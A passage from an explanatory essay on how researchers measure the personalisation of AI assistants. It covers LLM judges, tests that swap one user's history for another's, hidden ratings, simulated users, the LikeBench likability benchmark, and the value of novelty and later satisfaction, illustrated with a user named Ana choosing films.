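An LLM judge may still be a better stand-in for the user than a human stranger. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' readings of emotions in a text with the author's own labels. Both people and language models often misread the authors' emotions, but the models did better in nearly every comparison. This is only indirect support for LLM judges, because recognising an emotion in a text is a different task from predicting whether Ana will enjoy a film.

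A judge can't agree closely with human annotators who disagree among themselves, which may also partly explain some low correlations. The best judge in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* had a correlation of about 0.37 with human ratings, but the three annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.325. In *Puda* (2026), the correlation between a Gemini judge and the average of eight people was 0.53 for how well a suggestion matched the user's preferences and 0.45 for serendipity (roughly, pleasant surprise). For a personal recommendation, though, the average of several people's ratings may be the wrong target.

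### Swapping one user's history for another's

Some researchers test whether an answer depends on the user, rather than whether it is good. They replace the user's history with another person's and measure how far the score falls. If the score doesn't fall, the assistant isn't using the user's history.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show that a fall in the score can be misleading. Their main task was to choose which of 15 categories a user's news article belongs to, given up to six of the user's earlier articles. They varied the history and also trained a separate model that never saw one:

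| History supplied | Correct |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| Other users' articles, chosen to match the user's in category and content | 78.4% |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The usual test compares the first two rows and finds that the score falls by 10 points when a random history replaces the user's own. Most of that fall comes from the harm done by a misleading history. The model given the user's own history scored only 2.3 points above the model without histories, while the model given a random history scored 7.9 points below it. When the researchers replaced the articles with their category labels alone, the gap between the user's own history and a random one was still 86% as large, so the model was mostly responding to the subjects that a user writes about.

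The advantage was even less certain for users who weren't in the training data. Using their own history instead of a similar user's raised scores by 0.65 points, but a difference of zero was within the margin of error.

If researchers gave Ana's assistant the notes of someone who reads only cookery books, her film list would get much worse. That would show that the assistant had noticed the subject of the notes, but not that it understood what she likes about mysteries. Notes from someone who loves long, slow mysteries would make a better test.

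A very close match creates the opposite problem, because if the other reader wants exactly what Ana wants, the same list should suit them both and an unchanged score wouldn't indicate failure. Romanova and colleagues acknowledge that their closest matches can't separate a user's identity from preferences that users share. Sorting news is also very different from recommending films, so the small gains don't show that personal history is of little use in recommendations.

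*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses swaps ranging from single records matched on content to whole profiles. The strictest comparison had to leave out records with no close match. These may be the most distinctive records, so the comparison may understate how much the user's own history matters.

Each pair of situations in PairPref keeps the person the same and changes the circumstances. The pairs are good for testing whether a preference applies, but someone has to decide the right answer for each situation beforehand. They also can't show which of two suitable films Ana would enjoy more.

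### Hidden choices, simulated users and live ones

Researchers can use real opinions without running a new study by hiding some choices people have already made. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) builds a profile from 80% of the ratings in a dataset and asks a language model to judge the items in the other 20%. The researchers compare the model's ratings with the users' own and check whether both sets of ratings rank competing recommendation systems in the same order. The ranking test is easier to pass, because a judge that rated every film one star too high could still rank the systems correctly.

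The main weakness is that people have rated only what they have come across. If Ana has never heard of *Zero Focus*, it won't be among her hidden ratings, and an assistant that recommends it gets no credit even if she would love it. Fabbri and colleagues call this exposure bias, and it favours systems that suggest what users would have found anyway.

An LLM judge can estimate whether an unrated film suits the user, but language models approve too many films. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) therefore tells its judge to reject by default. When *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) compared an untrained judge's predictions with what people played or skipped, the judge had predicted most of the plays but also many that never happened. The researchers attribute this to the model's lack of information about how often people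 accept recommendations. If Ana plays 10 of 100 suggestions and the judge approves 45, including 9 of those 10, it has found 90% of her choices, but only 20% of its approvals are correct.

Hidden choices, like any choices, also don't always reflect what the user prefers. If Ana watched a film because her sister picked it, it would still count as one she wanted.

With simulated users, such as the travellers who chose flights, the right answer is known. But a language model playing the user may not keep to the preferences it was given. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests for this by changing a simulated user's appetite for risk, then asking which sales region the user would take on and which colour of phone case they would choose. The change should affect the choice of region but not the choice of colour.

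If the second answer changes too, the trait has affected an unrelated choice. For example, a simulated Ana who dislikes long novels might also turn down long holidays. An assistant that made the same unjustified inference would then score highly, particularly if it was built on the same language model as the simulation.

Live users who rate their own recommendations provide the most direct evidence, but collecting enough ratings is expensive. If users truly prefer one assistant's lists 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss. Comparing ten assistants on several kinds of request would take many more. The people who agree to share their history may also be unusually comfortable with personalisation.

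Live ratings are also limited because people usually give them before acting on the advice. The podcast listeners could play a segment of each episode, and the ChatGPT users read two answers. Both groups were predicting what would be good for them. Their predictions are probably better than a stranger's, but they can be wrong.

### LikeBench and liking over time

A single rating also can't show whether an assistant gets better as it learns about someone. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, tried to measure this over ten conversations. They created 50 fictional users with detailed personalities and ways of talking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played each user for five turns per conversation. After every reply, it scored the assistant from 1 to 5 on up to seven scales:

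- whether the reply suited the user's emotional state
- how well it matched the user's formality
- whether it was pitched at the user's level of knowledge
- whether it picked up cultural and other references
- how well its length suited the user
- whether its humour suited the user
- how naturally it brought back personal details from earlier, known as "callback"

The models are from 2025, so their ranking is out of date. GPT-5 came first with an average of 3.94, and Qwen3 came last with 2.87. GPT-5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4 on length because it often wrote more than the user wanted.

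Recalling more facts about a user didn't guarantee a higher score. Qwen3 listed 43 facts per user, 93% of them correct, and DeepSeek R1 listed 17, 86% of them correct, but DeepSeek R1's average likability score was 28% higher.

All five models improved over the first three conversations, though Qwen3 barely did, and all declined between the third and the sixth. GPT-5 then recovered somewhat, so its trend over the ten conversations was almost exactly flat. The researchers conclude that models adapt well in short exchanges but have difficulty staying likable in longer ones.

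The later conversations were also designed to be harder, with references to earlier ones, more noise and more emotionally demanding requests. The decline could therefore come from this added difficulty as much as from failing to adapt. Giving different users the same conversations in different orders would help separate the two.

The simulated users also never change. GPT-5 tended to introduce jokes as it learned more about a user, and it lost marks when the profile described someone who dislikes humour. A real person might have come to like the jokes, or found them more annoying by the tenth conversation. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because the same fixed profile determines every score.

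LikeBench uses a language model to estimate likability. The researchers checked these estimates against human judgement by reviewing the conversations for five of the 50 profiles, which is weak support for seven subjective scales. The callback scale rewards an assistant for naturally mentioning inessential personal details, but a test of over-personalisation might count the same remark as an error.

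None of the seven scales measures whether the user liked what the assistant recommended. An assistant could match Ana's humour and formality perfectly and still recommend a three-hour drama she wouldn't enjoy. Rahman and colleagues have measured something that matters to users, but their scales would have to be used alongside a score for the recommendations themselves.

### Novelty and later satisfaction

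A list of Ana's three favourite films would match her taste perfectly but might not help her, because she already knows them. A score can account for this by comparing a suggestion with what she would have watched without it. If she would otherwise watch a film she'd rate 7 out of 10, recommending that film adds nothing. An unfamiliar film with a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 5 has an expected rating of 7.4, so recommending it adds 0.4 on average, despite being riskier.

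On this reasoning, novelty has value because it helps people find things they would otherwise have missed. A recommendation shouldn't earn points for novelty alone, since an obscure film that Ana hates is still a bad recommendation. People also differ in how much novelty they want. Some listeners in Fabbri and colleagues' study preferred familiar, narrowly focused lists, while others wanted variety. A benchmark that gave everyone the same bonus for novelty would produce the wrong scores for one group or the other.

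Novelty is hard for anyone but the user to score. It was among the less reliable ratings in Müller and colleagues' study, probably because a stranger doesn't know what the user has already seen. A user like Ana can quickly tell whether a recommendation is new to her.

Later satisfaction should count for more than a first reaction, because people ask for a film in order to enjoy it. If Ana likes the sound of *Laura* on Friday but is bored by it that evening, her second opinion is better evidence about the recommendation. Her behaviour is weaker evidence than that opinion. Fabbri and colleagues point out that someone who stops a podcast after ten minutes may dislike it, be only mildly curious or have been distracted.

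Waiting for her to rate the films also causes problems. She will perhaps watch only one of the three, so the other two get no rating. Her enjoyment will depend partly on her mood and her company. The recommendations may also have changed her taste, especially if she had no settled opinion to begin with. And she could enjoy a mystery every Friday but be tired of them by the summer, which no single rating would show.

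Researchers could deal with some of this by randomly alternating weeks of personalised and generic lists, without telling people which they were getting. They could ask for one rating when the list arrives, another the morning after the film, and a third after a few months about the suggestions as a whole. Randomising the weeks would even out differences in mood and company, and the generic lists would show how often a list suits someone by luck. The three ratings should be reported separately, because researchers who combined them would be deciding for Ana how much a pleasant Friday is worth compared with a taste for something new.
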